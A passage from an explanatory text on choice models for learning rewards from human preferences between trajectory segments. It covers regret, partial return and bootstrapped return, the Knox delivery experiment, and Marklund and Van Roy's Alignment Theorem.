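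| From A2 to the mud, to B3, then a bump | From A2 a bump, then to the mud, then to B3 | 5 and 5 | 0.50 |

In the pair with the closed-off tiles, the robot makes identical moves and collects identical rewards, so the different alternatives account for the whole gap. Regret doesn't capture the order of events, so it can't distinguish the two segments in the last pair, which contain the same two mistakes in a different order.

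### When regret and partial return agree

The two models sometimes make the same predictions. Write Σ for the partial return of a segment and ΔV for its end value minus its start value. When outcomes are certain, the gap that goes into the logistic function is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1) = (\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2) + (\Delta V_1 - \Delta V_2)$$

The partial-return model contains only the first bracket. Knox and colleagues point out that the second bracket vanishes if both segments begin in the same state and run until the task ends, because the start values are then equal and the end values are both 0. On the floor where outcomes are certain, a full trip around the mud has a return of −4 and a regret of 0, and a full trip through it has a return of −8 and a regret of 4. The trips differ by 4 on either measure, so both models give a probability of 0.98 that the trip around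 the mud is preferred.

Algebraically, the two models also make equal predictions when both segments share a start state and an end state, even in the middle of a task. This is why neither model could distinguish the two orders of events in the table.

When outcomes depend on chance, partial return and regret can rank even complete episodes differently. In the previous section's task with a safe and a risky action, every episode starts in the same state and lasts one step. Partial return ranks the episodes by what the agent won or lost, while regret ranks them by which action it took.

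### Why regret-based choices reveal the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, so unlimited choices generated by it always determine the set of optimal policies. The proof has five steps:

1. *The learner reproduces every choice probability.* The true reward function and discount factor fit the unlimited data perfectly, so any others that minimise the loss must fit perfectly too.
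2. *A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise.* No action has a positive optimal advantage. Regret is therefore a sum of terms that are zero or positive, and it can only be zero if every term is.
3. *The choice probabilities rank all segments by regret.* Evaluators prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time, and they split evenly when the regrets are equal.
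4. *The segments at the top of the ranking are exactly those made of optimal actions.* Every state has at least one optimal action, so segments with zero regret always exist.
5. *The top segments contain every optimal action.* A segment can begin in any state with any optimal action and continue optimally from there. An optimal policy is one that uses only these actions.

The true and the learned reward produce the same ranking, so they have the same top segments and hence the same optimal policies.

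On the floor where outcomes are certain, ten of the robot's 32 possible moves have zero regret. An evaluator comparing single moves would be indifferent among those ten and prefer each of them to any of the other 22. From these preferences we can work out every optimal route, though not the reward for every move.

The proof assumes very little about noise. It works for logistic noise, for an evaluator who never makes a mistake, and for anything in between that satisfies step 3.

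In the safe-or-risky task, the regrets are:

| Segment | If a win is worth 11 | If a win is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, wins | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risky action, loses | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe action | 0.5 | 0 |

If a win is worth 11, a perfectly consistent evaluator prefers either risky segment to the safe one, and if a win is worth 9, she prefers the safe one. One answer is therefore enough to identify the best action, whereas perfectly consistent choices based on partial return never identify it. With logistic noise, she prefers the better action 62% of the time, and the majority of 51 answers would be right about 96% of the time. Under the partial-return model, thousands of comparisons were barely enough.

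Knox and colleagues explain that an evaluator who judges by regret sees one outcome but judges the choice by all the outcomes it could have had, so her answer contains information about their probabilities and rewards.

Regret also removes the problem of the added constant. In the earlier example, the exit loses 10 points and the two-move detour loses 8. Subtracting 3 points from every reward makes the exit better, at −13 against −14. When evaluators compare the exit with the first move of the detour, the partial-return model predicts that 99.8% prefer the detour both before and after this change. The regret model predicts 88% before and 27% after.

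The discount factor can also be recovered, even from one-step segments, because it affects the state and action values. For a choice between 1 point now and 1.5 points on the next step, the regret model predicts that evaluators prefer to wait 59% of the time if the discount factor is 0.9 and 44% of the time if it is 0.5.

Knox and colleagues tested how well the models learn from a limited number of comparisons. They generated 100 grid tasks with deterministic outcomes and trained each model on choices that followed its own formula. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, whether or not the choices were noisy.

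### What the evaluator has to know

The theorem shows what could be learned from evaluators who judge by regret, but not whether people can judge this way. Doing so is demanding because they would have to compare each segment with the best available choice.

The regret model assumes that an evaluator can recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less realistic when she has little expertise. A chess beginner can see that giving away a queen is a mistake, but not that a quiet pawn move was the only way to save the game. Much work on learning from demonstrations similarly assumes that people can perform a task optimally or nearly so. Knox and colleagues deliberately tested human evaluators on a delivery task where bad moves are easy to spot but the best move is hard to find, and the regret model still predicted their choices better than partial return did.

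*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that a learner can recover a suitable reward function even if the evaluator measures each action against a policy that isn't optimal, as long as the learner knows that policy and the environment. A learner who assumes the wrong policy can misinterpret the evaluator's choices. Suppose an evaluator expects any robot on A2 to cut through the mud, for a return of −7. A robot that goes north instead does 4 points better than she expected, while a robot that goes east from A3 does as well as she expected. She prefers the move from A2 98% of the time. A learner who assumes that she compares both moves with optimal behaviour would expect an even split, since both are optimal.

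The evaluator also needs correct beliefs about how the environment works, and Marklund and Van Roy's main objection concerns this requirement. Suppose she wrongly believes that a wall separates A3 from B3. She then thinks a robot on A2 should go back through A1 and around the other side, so she assigns no regret to a move south and 2 points of regret to a move north. She prefers the move south 88% of the time, while an evaluator who knew there was no wall would prefer the move north 88% of the time.

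If the learner's model has no wall and assumes that she knows this, it has to attribute her answers to her goals. It will infer a reward function under which going north from A2 is bad in itself. A robot trained on that reward goes back from A2 and takes five moves to reach the goal instead of three, which would be optimal if the wall she imagines were there. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the point with a grid that an evaluator wrongly believes to wrap around at the edges. They add that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people can't make well themselves. Correct beliefs are hardest to guarantee in those tasks.

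This seriously limits the theorem, but it isn't a reason to go back to partial return. Choices that follow partial return don't depend on beliefs about the future. But Marklund and Van Roy show that when people judge by regret and their beliefs are false, fitting the partial-return model also misleads the learner. The false beliefs have already affected the answers, and neither formula separates them from the evaluator's goals.

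The opposite mismatch can also do damage. Marklund and Van Roy describe an agent that can stay in a good state or move to a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a small negative reward, for example -0.1 per step, and moving out of it gives 0. Any action in the bad state gives -1. An evaluator who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers moving out to staying. A learner that is built to assume she judges by regret rates moving out as the better decision and sends the agent to the bad state.

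The regret model assumes that evaluators judge decisions and ignore luck. In the safe-or-risky task with a win worth 11 points, it predicts that they are indifferent between seeing the agent win 11 and seeing it lose 10, since both follow from the same good decision. For the lottery ticket that loses $1.90 on average, it predicts a 13% chance that an evaluator prefers the purchase, whether the ticket wins a million dollars or nothing, but many people would surely prefer the purchase if the ticket won.

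Deterministic regret would fit an evaluator who judges by results, but it does not keep the guarantee. In the safe-or-risky task, it ranks the three outcomes in the same order however much the win is worth, as partial return does.

### Other meanings of regret

In online learning, where an algorithm makes a decision in each of many rounds, regret usually means the gap between its total reward and that of the best single option in hindsight. This gap depends partly on luck. Suppose an agent faces the safe-or-risky task ten times with a win worth 11 and takes the risky action every time. If it wins four times and loses six, its total is −16, and its regret in hindsight is 16 because the safe action would have earned 0. Its regret as Knox and colleagues define it is 0, because it made the best decision in every round. Online learning also uses regret to evaluate algorithms, not to model how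 people choose.

Economists use "regret" to mean an emotion. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, starts from evidence that people facing uncertain sums of money don't always maximise the expected utility of their final wealth. A common explanation is that doing so consistently is too demanding. Bell explores the possibility that people also care about things other than money. Someone who learns that another option would have turned out better may feel a sense of loss, and may give up some money to avoid it. Counting regret as part of an outcome would explain some apparent paradoxes, and Bell suggests that it may also make expected utility a more convincing guide to what people should do.

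In Bell's account, a forgone outcome changes how good the actual outcome is for the person who chose. A person who takes the safe 0 and then learns that the gamble would have won 11 is worse off than one who takes the 0 and never finds out. The regret of a segment depends instead on what the alternatives were worth on average, and the evaluator is judging someone else's decision, so this effect is absent.

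The two ideas also differ in the patterns of choice they allow. As Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, note, regret theory permits circular preferences. Suppose three options pay the following amounts, depending on which of three equally likely events occurs:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| **Y** | $2 | $3 | $1 |
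| **Z** | $3 | $1 | $2 |

Y beats X by $1 in two events, and X beats Y by $2 in the third. If regret grows with the square of the amount missed, missing $2 once outweighs missing $1 twice, so the person chooses X over Y. By the same reasoning, she chooses Y over Z and Z over X. Loomes and Sugden show that, in their generalised version of the theory, such a person need not cycle through these choices forever, and nobody can exploit the cycle to bankrupt her.

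The regret model can't produce this cycle, because it gives each segment a single score. All three options pay $2 on average, so choosing any of them has a regret of 0, and the model predicts an even split in every pair.

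## Expected future reward: judging a segment by where it leads

An evaluator who prefers buying a winning lottery ticket to keeping the money isn't judging by regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision whether or not it won. In other tasks, she may consider both the rewards inside the clip and the state in which it leaves the agent. Two scores combine these factors. *Change in expected return* assumes that she knows the expected future reward, while *bootstrapped return* assumes only that she has an estimate of it.

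### Change in expected return

For a segment of *n* moves, the change in expected return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

This is deterministic regret with its sign reversed. It predicts the same choices as regret when every outcome is certain, but when outcomes depend on chance, it also counts luck, which regret leaves out.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* illustrates the difference with a delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point for every move and gains 50 when it reaches its destination, which ends the game. If it drives into a tunnel, it comes out of another tunnel picked at random. One tunnel has a sheep on top, and if the vehicle comes out there, it loses 50 points and the game ends.

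Suppose the vehicle is six moves from its destination by road, so its state value is 44. A tunnel beside the vehicle has two equally likely exits, one a single move from the destination and the other under the sheep.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives one tile along the road | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters the tunnel and comes out near the destination | −1 | 4 | 45.5 |
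| Enters the tunnel and hits the sheep | −51 | −95 | 45.5 |

The three scores predict different preferences when an evaluator compares the lucky trip through the tunnel with the drive along the road. Partial return predicts an even split. The change in expected return predicts that she will prefer the tunnel 98% of the time, because the vehicle ended up closer to its destination than could have been expected. Regret predicts that she almost never will, because entering the tunnel was a terrible gamble.

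The average of 4 and −95 is −45.5, which is the negative of the regret for entering the tunnel. This relationship holds for any single move, since good and bad luck cancel on average. The evaluator's choices don't average out this way, because the logistic curve is almost flat for large gaps. If she judges by the change in expected return, she prefers the tunnel in 98% of the lucky pairs and almost none of the unlucky ones, or 49% overall. A learner that treats her answers as based on regret must give the lucky and unlucky trips the same score, so it would estimate that entering the tunnel is only about 0.04 points worse than driving on. If three out of four exits were good, she would prefer the tunnel 74% of the time, and the learner would rate entering it as the better decision, even though it still loses about 21 points on average.

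### Bootstrapped return

Both regret and the change in expected return use the true optimal values, which an evaluator may not know. Marklund and Van Roy replace them with whatever the evaluator expects:

$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

Here V, without a star, is the evaluator's estimate of future reward. It may be too high or too low, and it need not assume that the agent will behave optimally. The segment's rewards plus V form the "N-step return", which reinforcement learning algorithms have long used to estimate a long sum of rewards from its first few terms. According to Marklund and Van Roy, Knox and colleagues briefly explored a version with optimal values.

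In the example with the two car clips, an evaluator who sees that the crash is unavoidable almost always prefers the escape. Another evaluator might believe that the driver in the first clip will brake in time. She would then give that clip's last moment a value of 0 and prefer the clip 98% of the time. Both evaluators dislike crashes equally and disagree only about whether one is coming.

Bootstrapped return also leaves out the value of the start state, which can matter only when the two segments start in different places. On the tiled floor, the robot that goes from A1 to A2 to A3 and the one that goes from B3 to A3 and bumps into the wall have equal partial returns and end on the same tile. Their bootstrapped returns are therefore equal whatever the evaluator thinks A3 is worth, whereas the change in expected return, like regret, favours the first robot. Marklund and Van Roy note that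 adding a term for the start state would let their model cover this case.

### Separating goals from beliefs

A choice can reflect what someone wants or what they think will happen. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, an assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream but thinks vegetables are healthier, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

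Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the problem for reward learning with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Path A has a partial return of −1 and takes the robot to the left end of a grid. Path B has a partial return of −2. An evaluator who thinks the left end is a dead end prefers B. But if she thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she prefers A.

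For example, the grid might be a row of seven tiles with the treasure on the last one. The robot loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. It starts on the second tile. Path A is one move left and path B is two moves right.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Estimated end value if she thinks the row has edges | 4 | 7 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 |
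| Estimated end value if she thinks the row wraps around | 9 | 7 |
| Bootstrapped return | 8 | 5 |

An evaluator who thinks the row has edges prefers B 88% of the time, and one who thinks it wraps around prefers A 95% of the time. Partial return predicts that each evaluator prefers A 73% of the time.

Now suppose the row has edges, and the evaluator wrongly believes it wraps around. A learner draws different conclusions from her preference for A depending on which score it assumes.

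A learner that assumes **partial return** attributes her answers only to rewards inside the paths. If she compares single moves from the second tile, it infers that moving left earns 2 points more than moving right, although each move loses 1 point. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of this kind, such a learner treats the evaluator's estimate of each state's value as that state's reward. This can make a robot pursue a means as if it were the goal.

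**Regret.** As with the imagined wall on the tiled floor, this learner mistakes the evaluator's false belief for a goal. It infers a large reward for moving left from the first tile, so the trained robot goes to the left edge and keeps pushing against it.

**Bootstrapped return.** This learner estimates the reward function and the evaluator's expectations together. It can separate them by comparing segments that end on the same tile, because her estimate of the future reward from that tile cancels. If one robot reaches the first tile in one move and another reaches it in two, she prefers the shorter segment 73% of the time, however much reward she expects at the left end. The learner infers that each move loses 1 point and attributes the rest of her preference for A to a high estimate for the first tile. To train the robot, it discards that estimate and uses the reward function with the correct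 map, so the robot goes right and reaches the treasure in five moves.

In a simulation, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward function from two artificial evaluators, only one of which believed that the robot could pass through walls.

The separation works only if the evaluator judges by bootstrapped return. If she judges by regret, she chooses each segment in the last pair equally often, because she believes every move in both is the best one available. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return would then infer that these moves carry no penalty. As Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge, the false belief then ends up in the learned reward.

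### Capturing the queen

In chess, someone who wants only to win will often prefer a clip in which her side captures the opponent's queen. Marklund and Van Roy argue that the learner should still infer that winning is her only goal, and that she values the capture because she believes it leads to a win.

Suppose a win is worth 10 points and nothing else earns a reward. The evaluator thinks her side has a 50% chance of winning with the opponent's queen on the board and a 90% chance without it. She values the two positions at 5 and 9, so she prefers the capture 98% of the time. A learner that assumes partial return has to give the capture itself about 4 points, since neither clip shows the end of the game. A program trained on that reward might take a queen that the opponent offers as bait.

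A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can compare two clips that end in the same position, one that shows the queen's capture and one that starts after it. An evaluator who cares only about winning is indifferent between them. If she also enjoys captures for their own sake, she prefers the clip that shows the capture, and the learner should then give the capture a reward.

### The Alignment Theorem

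Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result, which they call the Alignment Theorem. It connects the preferences the learner can observe, which are between segments (written ⪰∂), to the preferences it needs to train a policy, which are between whole futures (written ⪰). A future here is a *lottery*, a probability distribution over endless sequences of states and actions. Nobody could compare such lotteries directly, because they contain too much information.

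The theorem rests on two axioms.

*Reward representation.* Some reward function *r* expresses the evaluator's preferences between lotteries. Write v(ℓ, γ) for the expected return of lottery ℓ with discount factor γ. Then

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \left[ v(\ell,\gamma) - v(\ell',\gamma) \right] \ge 0$$

She prefers the lottery with the higher average reward per step, and if the averages are equal, the one that gains more along the way.

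*Alignment.* The evaluator imagines a policy and a set of transition probabilities that continue any segment into an endless future. Write L(σ) for the lottery that begins with segment σ and continues as she imagines. Then

$$\sigma \succeq_\partial \sigma' \iff L(\sigma) \succeq L(\sigma')$$

She therefore prefers a segment exactly when she prefers the future she thinks will follow from it. The future she imagines may be wrong, but the long-run share of time it spends in each state must not depend on where it starts.

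If both axioms hold, the theorem says:

1. There are functions *r* and V such that the evaluator prefers segments with higher bootstrapped return.
2. For any such pair, *r* also expresses her preferences between lotteries.

If a learner finds any reward function and value estimate that together fit all her choices, it can therefore train a policy on that reward function, even if the transition probabilities she imagined are wrong.

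Marklund and Van Roy prove the first part using the condition on long-run shares, which implies that every future the evaluator imagines settles to the same average reward per step. Subtracting this average from every reward makes the infinite sum finite. It can then be split into the sum of adjusted rewards inside the segment and the sum of those afterwards. The second sum depends only on the end state, because the evaluator imagines the future from that state alone. The two sums together form a bootstrapped return.

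The second part requires showing that no essentially different reward function would fit the same choices. When two segments end in the same state, V cancels and the evaluator ranks them by partial return. Comparing single steps then shows the order of the rewards, and comparing longer segments shows their relative sizes. For instance, if the agent in the safe-or-risky task plays many rounds, the evaluator can compare a segment containing one win and one loss of 10 with one containing two safe outcomes. She prefers the mixed segment if a win is worth 11 and the safe one if a win is worth 9. An evaluator who made no mistakes but compared only single rounds would give the same answers in both cases.

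Marklund and Van Roy extend this argument to longer and longer mixtures to show that any reward function that fits must be the true one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Neither change affects the ranking of endless futures. The evaluator's beliefs enter the reward only through the average subtracted in the first part of the proof, which is a constant.

The added constant that caused problems on the tiled floor is harmless here because the theorem covers only tasks that never end. To apply the theorem to a task that does end, a learner has to treat the end as a state where the agent stays and keeps receiving the constant.

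With the theorem's result, the scores compare as follows:

| Score | What it depends on | Beliefs it assumes | What unlimited choices recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards inside the segment | None about the future | The reward function, if noise or varied segments reveal the sizes of the rewards and the added constant |
| Regret | How each action compares with the best one available | The evaluator knows the environment and the optimal values | The set of optimal policies |
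| Change in expected return | Rewards inside the segment and the true values of its start and end states | The same as for regret | The same as for regret when outcomes are certain, but without that guarantee when they are not |
| Bootstrapped return | Rewards inside the segment and the evaluator's estimate for the end state | The evaluator's own, correct or not | The reward function up to scale and a constant, if the axioms hold |

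### What the theorem requires

The proof requires comparisons that a researcher may be unable to show the evaluator, because Marklund and Van Roy count any sequence of states and actions as a segment, even an impossible one. On the tiled floor, their argument uses segments in which the robot moves north from A1 a hundred times in a row without coming back to A1. They note that short segments can be enough if the evaluator's choices have logistic noise, but the learner then again relies on her mistakes to work out the sizes of the rewards.

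The condition on long-run shares excludes some permanent consequences. Marklund and Van Roy interpret it as a belief that each segment has only a passing effect on what comes later. In their example, the agent can stay in a good state and lose 0.1 per step, or move to a bad state and lose 1 per step. If the evaluator imagines that the agent will remain wherever the segment leaves it, the gap between the two futures grows by 0.9 with every step, without limit. She will then prefer any segment that ends in the good state to any that ends in the bad one, no matter how much the agent lost during it, and no finite value for the end state can represent that preference. The theorem does apply if she thinks the agent will always return to the good state.

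A game of chess meets the condition even though it can end in a win or a loss. Both results can lead to the same "game over" state, where nothing further happens, and the reward for winning can be given on the last move. The difficulty arises when outcomes have different effects that never end, such as lasting damage, which is often what an evaluator most wants to prevent.

The first axiom can fail as well. An evaluator might want a delivery van to divide its time equally between two districts and dislike it spending all its time in either. If the reward depends only on where the van is, an equal split gets the average of the two districts' rewards. That average can't be higher than both rewards, so no reward function of this kind expresses her preference. Including past visits in the state would solve the problem, provided the learner knows that they matter. Marklund and Van Roy call it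 a strong assumption that the reward depends on a state the learner observes, and they expect that further work can relax it.

They also give a counterexample to their own second axiom. It has two states and a single action, which earns 1 point in state 1 and loses 1 point in state 2. The evaluator judges by partial return, so her estimate of the future is 0 everywhere. She gives a score of 1 to a segment that earns the point in state 1 and ends in state 2, and a score of 0 to an empty segment that stays in state 1, so she prefers the first. No imagined future explains this preference, because an agent still in state 1 is about to earn the same point and will at worst end up in state 2 afterward. The empty segment should therefore lead to a future at least as good as that of the segment she prefers.

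Her choices still reveal the correct rewards, so the axiom is stricter than it needs to be. Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding a fictitious third state and a fictitious second action, both with a reward of 0. They let the evaluator imagine that the agent always takes the new action after the segment and then stays in the new state forever. Everything after the segment is then worth 0, which matches her estimate, so the theorem applies. A corollary shows that the learned reward remains valid when the learner ignores the fictitious state and action.

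The same device works for any estimate V. If the fictitious action gives a one-time reward of V(s) when taken in state *s*, and the fictitious state gives no reward afterwards, the imagined future is worth V(s). The evaluator's choices then only need to depend on the true rewards inside the segment plus a number attached to its end state, and her estimates no longer have to form a coherent belief about a possible future.

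This is still a substantial restriction. An evaluator who gives a robot credit for how far it has come violates it, because she takes the start state into account. So does an evaluator who learns from what she watches. If she sees the robot bump into the left edge of the treasure grid, she may realise that the row doesn't wrap around and lower her estimate for the first tile. Two segments with the same rewards and the same end state can then receive different scores, because she saw the edge in only one. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling such an evaluator as uncertain about the environment, with beliefs that change as she watches, but they leave this to future work.

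## What people's comparisons depend on

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return often predict different answers for the same pair of segments. Researchers need to know the true reward to test which prediction best matches people's answers, but in ordinary reward learning it is unknown. Knox and colleagues therefore invented a reward function and taught it to people before asking them to compare segments.

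### The delivery experiment

A van drives across a ten-by-ten grid, one tile at a time, until it reaches its destination or hits a sheep. The rewards are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Move on white road | −1 |
| Move on brick road | −2 |
| Coin on the tile | 1 extra |
| Roadblock on the tile | −1 extra |
| Reaching the destination | 50, and the task ends |
| Hitting a sheep | −50, and the task ends |

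A coin stays on its tile after the van drives over it, but it at most cancels the cost of the road, so the van can't make money by driving in circles. This version of the game has no random tunnels, and every move has only one possible outcome.

Knox and colleagues recruited evaluators in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars and set the goal of maximising the van's financial outcome. People drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then played two rounds on the map used for the comparisons. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. They could prefer either segment, call the two the same, or answer "can't tell", which the analysis leaves out.

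Of the 143 participants, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the rules. Another 35 at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Knox and colleagues dropped both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons, about 36 per person.

The sheep rule probably didn't favour either model, since both predict that almost nobody prefers the collision. The test of the rules may have favoured people who think ahead. Two of its seven questions asked whether driving into a roadblock or onto bricks is ever a good choice, and the right answer to both was yes. Someone who counts only immediate costs would say no. Those two mistakes alone wouldn't have excluded anyone, but a person who made them could make fewer other mistakes before being excluded.

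### The influence of state values

When outcomes are certain, the regret model takes the difference in partial return between two segments and adds only the difference in how much the state value changed. If this second difference affects people's answers, it should do so even among pairs with the same difference in partial return.

Suppose one van drives three tiles towards the destination and crosses a roadblock it could have avoided, for a partial return of −4. It ends three moves closer, so its state value rises by 3. A second van drives forward, back and forward again, for a partial return of −3, and its state value rises by 1. The partial-return model gives a 27% probability that an evaluator prefers the first van. Regret is the loss minus the rise in state value, which is 1 for the first van and 2 for the second, so the regret model gives the first van a 73% probability.

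Now suppose the first van instead drives three tiles away from the destination, again with a partial return of −4. Its state value falls by 3, so its regret is 7. The regret model's probability drops below 1%, while the partial-return model's stays at 27%.

Knox and colleagues tested pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly $1 or exactly $2, the only gaps with enough varied pairs. For each gap, they calculated the rank correlation between the change in state value and people's answers. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when one quantity doesn't tend to rise or fall with the other. The partial-return model predicts zero, but the correlations were at least 0.3, with p below 0.0001, so chance alone would very rarely produce them.

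A standard test of this kind treats every answer as independent, but each person gave dozens, so the p-value is probably too small. Still, the result is hard to explain if evaluators judge by partial return alone.

It is weaker evidence that people judge by regret. On this map, a rise in state value mostly means the van has moved closer to its destination, so an evaluator who simply likes to see progress would give similar answers without working out the best route.

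### How well the models predict individual answers

Knox and colleagues also measured each model's cross-entropy loss on the human answers. They gave each model one adjustable factor for how consistently people choose, fitted it on nine tenths of the data and calculated the loss on the remaining tenth. They repeated this until they had tested on every tenth.

A loss is easier to interpret as a probability. Raising e to the power of minus the average loss gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the answer a person really gave:

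| Choice model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mix of start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

A forecaster who is equally sure of every prediction, and is right exactly as often as she expects, would have the same loss as the partial-return model if she were right 69% of the time, and the same loss as the regret model if she were right 74% of the time.

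The regret model reduces the loss from that of a coin toss by about 1.6 times as much as the partial return model does, but more than four fifths of the coin toss's loss remains. No model could reduce the loss to zero, because the loss on a "same" answer is at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts, and when two people disagree about a pair, no single probability fits both answers.

Small differences in how well the models predict each answer add up over a dataset. If the answers are treated as independent, all 1,812 together are about 10³⁷ times more probable under the regret model than under the partial-return model. There is therefore little doubt that the regret model fits the answers better, although neither model predicts a single answer well.

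The size of the difference depends on which pairs people saw. There were nearly 30 million possible pairs, and Knox and colleagues deliberately picked many for which the two models predict different preferences. With randomly chosen pairs, the models' predictions would probably match more often and their losses would be closer.

The fitted mix in the last row of the table gives separate weights to the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. The other scores are special cases of it, as this comparison shows, with the weight on partial return set to 1:

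| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct estimates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the human answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to the money it made or lost on the way. They gave the starting position about half the weight it has in regret, so their comparisons fell midway between regret and bootstrapped return.

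The fit also shows how noisy the answers were. Before rescaling, the weight on partial return was 0.34, so if two segments were otherwise equal, an extra dollar in one raised the probability of choosing it from 50% to only 58%. With a weight of 1, the plain logistic formula would give 73%.

### Policies learned from the answers

To test whether a better choice model leads to better behaviour, Knox and colleagues randomly divided the 1,812 comparisons into training sets of equal size and fitted a reward function to each set under both models. They then worked out the best policy for each learned reward and scored it on the true one. Random driving scored 0, optimal driving scored 1, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

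| Comparisons in each training set | Number of sets | Near-optimal policies | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | More often with regret | 0.076 |
| 36 | 50 | More often with regret | 0.003 |
| 91 | 20 | More often with regret | 0.007 |
| 181 | 10 | Always, with both models | 0.028 |
| 362 | 5 | Always, with both models | 0.043 |
| 906 | 2 | Always, with both models | Not tested |
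| 1,812 | 1 | Always, with both models | Not tested |

With 181 or more comparisons, the choice of model made little practical difference on this map, though the regret model still scored slightly higher with 15 of the 18 larger training sets.

The learned rewards were also tested on 100 new maps with the same dollar amounts. The regret and partial-return models did about equally well with the smallest training sets and with three of the four largest sizes. The regret model did better with the sizes in between and with sets of 362 comparisons. The differences were largest with sets of 91 and 362, where the partial-return model failed to produce a near-optimal policy about twice as often as the regret model.

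The partial-return model does better in these results than it otherwise would, because about a fifth of the comparisons come from a second round of data collection done only to help it. Without the early endings that this round supplied, partial return scored −12.7. Regret scored 0.999 on the 1,437 comparisons from the first round alone.

The score of −12.7 is weak evidence of how people judge, because without early endings the partial-return model also does worse when a program generates the choices by partial return. The difference in loss and the correlation with state value are better evidence.

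Regret depends on state values, which change whenever the learned reward function changes, and recalculating them each time would be slow. Knox and colleagues instead estimated them from 70 policies prepared in advance, leaving out any that was optimal for the true reward. Learning still took longer than with partial return, and the loss fluctuated so much during training that they kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

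### Limits of the delivery data

The learner in this experiment had to fit only six numbers, the weights of six features of the task. A neural network that learns a reward from video has far more to fit, so 181 comparisons on this map may correspond to a very large number for such a network. If so, the rows of the table where regret has a clear advantage could be more relevant, but this is a guess from one small task.

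Because every move has a deterministic outcome, the data can't separate regret from the change in expected return. They can't show whether an evaluator would rate a van's route lower because of bad luck, or prefer a lottery ticket because it won. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* therefore cites the dataset as evidence that both scores match people's preferences better than partial return does.

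Participants also had to learn the goal of the task, whereas evaluators in practice bring their own goals and aren't told prices such as $2 for a brick road. Knowing exact prices might encourage people to add up the costs in each clip. Playing complete rounds and hearing that the goal is the final profit might encourage them to consider what happens after the clip. The fitted weights therefore describe people prepared in this way, and later experiments deliberately tried to change people's answers.

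*SP3O*, from August 2026, still cites the 2022 experiment as the challenge to partial return, and places its own choice model between partial return and regret. Its argument is that people who watch a segment can form an idea of what the agent will do next without knowing what the best behaviour is. That would fit the reduced weight on the start value, though the delivery data don't test it directly.

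### Credit for progress in games and robot tasks

Marklund and Van Roy find further evidence against partial return in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments. They interpret the results as showing that learned rewards express anticipated rewards, and conclude that people's choices probably depend on anticipated rewards too.

The passage they cite doesn't support the second step. With 1,400 comparisons, policies trained on the learned reward scored slightly higher than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to all behaviour that usually comes before high reward. But those comparisons came from the synthetic evaluator, whose answers are based only on the true rewards within each clip, not on any that might follow.

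The credit for earlier behaviour must therefore have come from fitting the network to people's comparisons. A clip might show a robot's leg pushing off and then its body moving forward. Even if only the forward movement earns a reward, a person's answer shows only that the whole clip was better, so the network can spread the credit over both movements.

The same experiments contain better evidence from people judging clips of the driving game Enduro. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it gets little reward to learn from. According to Christiano and colleagues, human evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, even though the instructions told them to judge only what they saw in the clip. The resulting agent did better than one trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm.

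An evaluator who favours the car that is catching up may expect it to overtake, or may think that catching up is good driving. Both explanations conflict with a partial return calculated from the game's score, but only the first involves anticipation. The result also comes from a single training run, and nobody fitted competing choice models to the answers.

Human feedback also beat synthetic feedback for a four-legged robot called Ant, but the evaluators had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The advantage came from those instructions, so it isn't evidence of how people judge without them.

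The instructions generally pushed people towards partial return. Evaluators of Atari games had to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and ignore how the agent got into its situation, such as how many lives it had left. If a clip began after the agent had died, they had to treat its play as average. Someone who follows these rules gives no weight to the start state and little to the future. The partial-return model may therefore fit such answers better than it fits the delivery data, though Christiano and colleagues didn't measure this.

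### A painful episode with a better end

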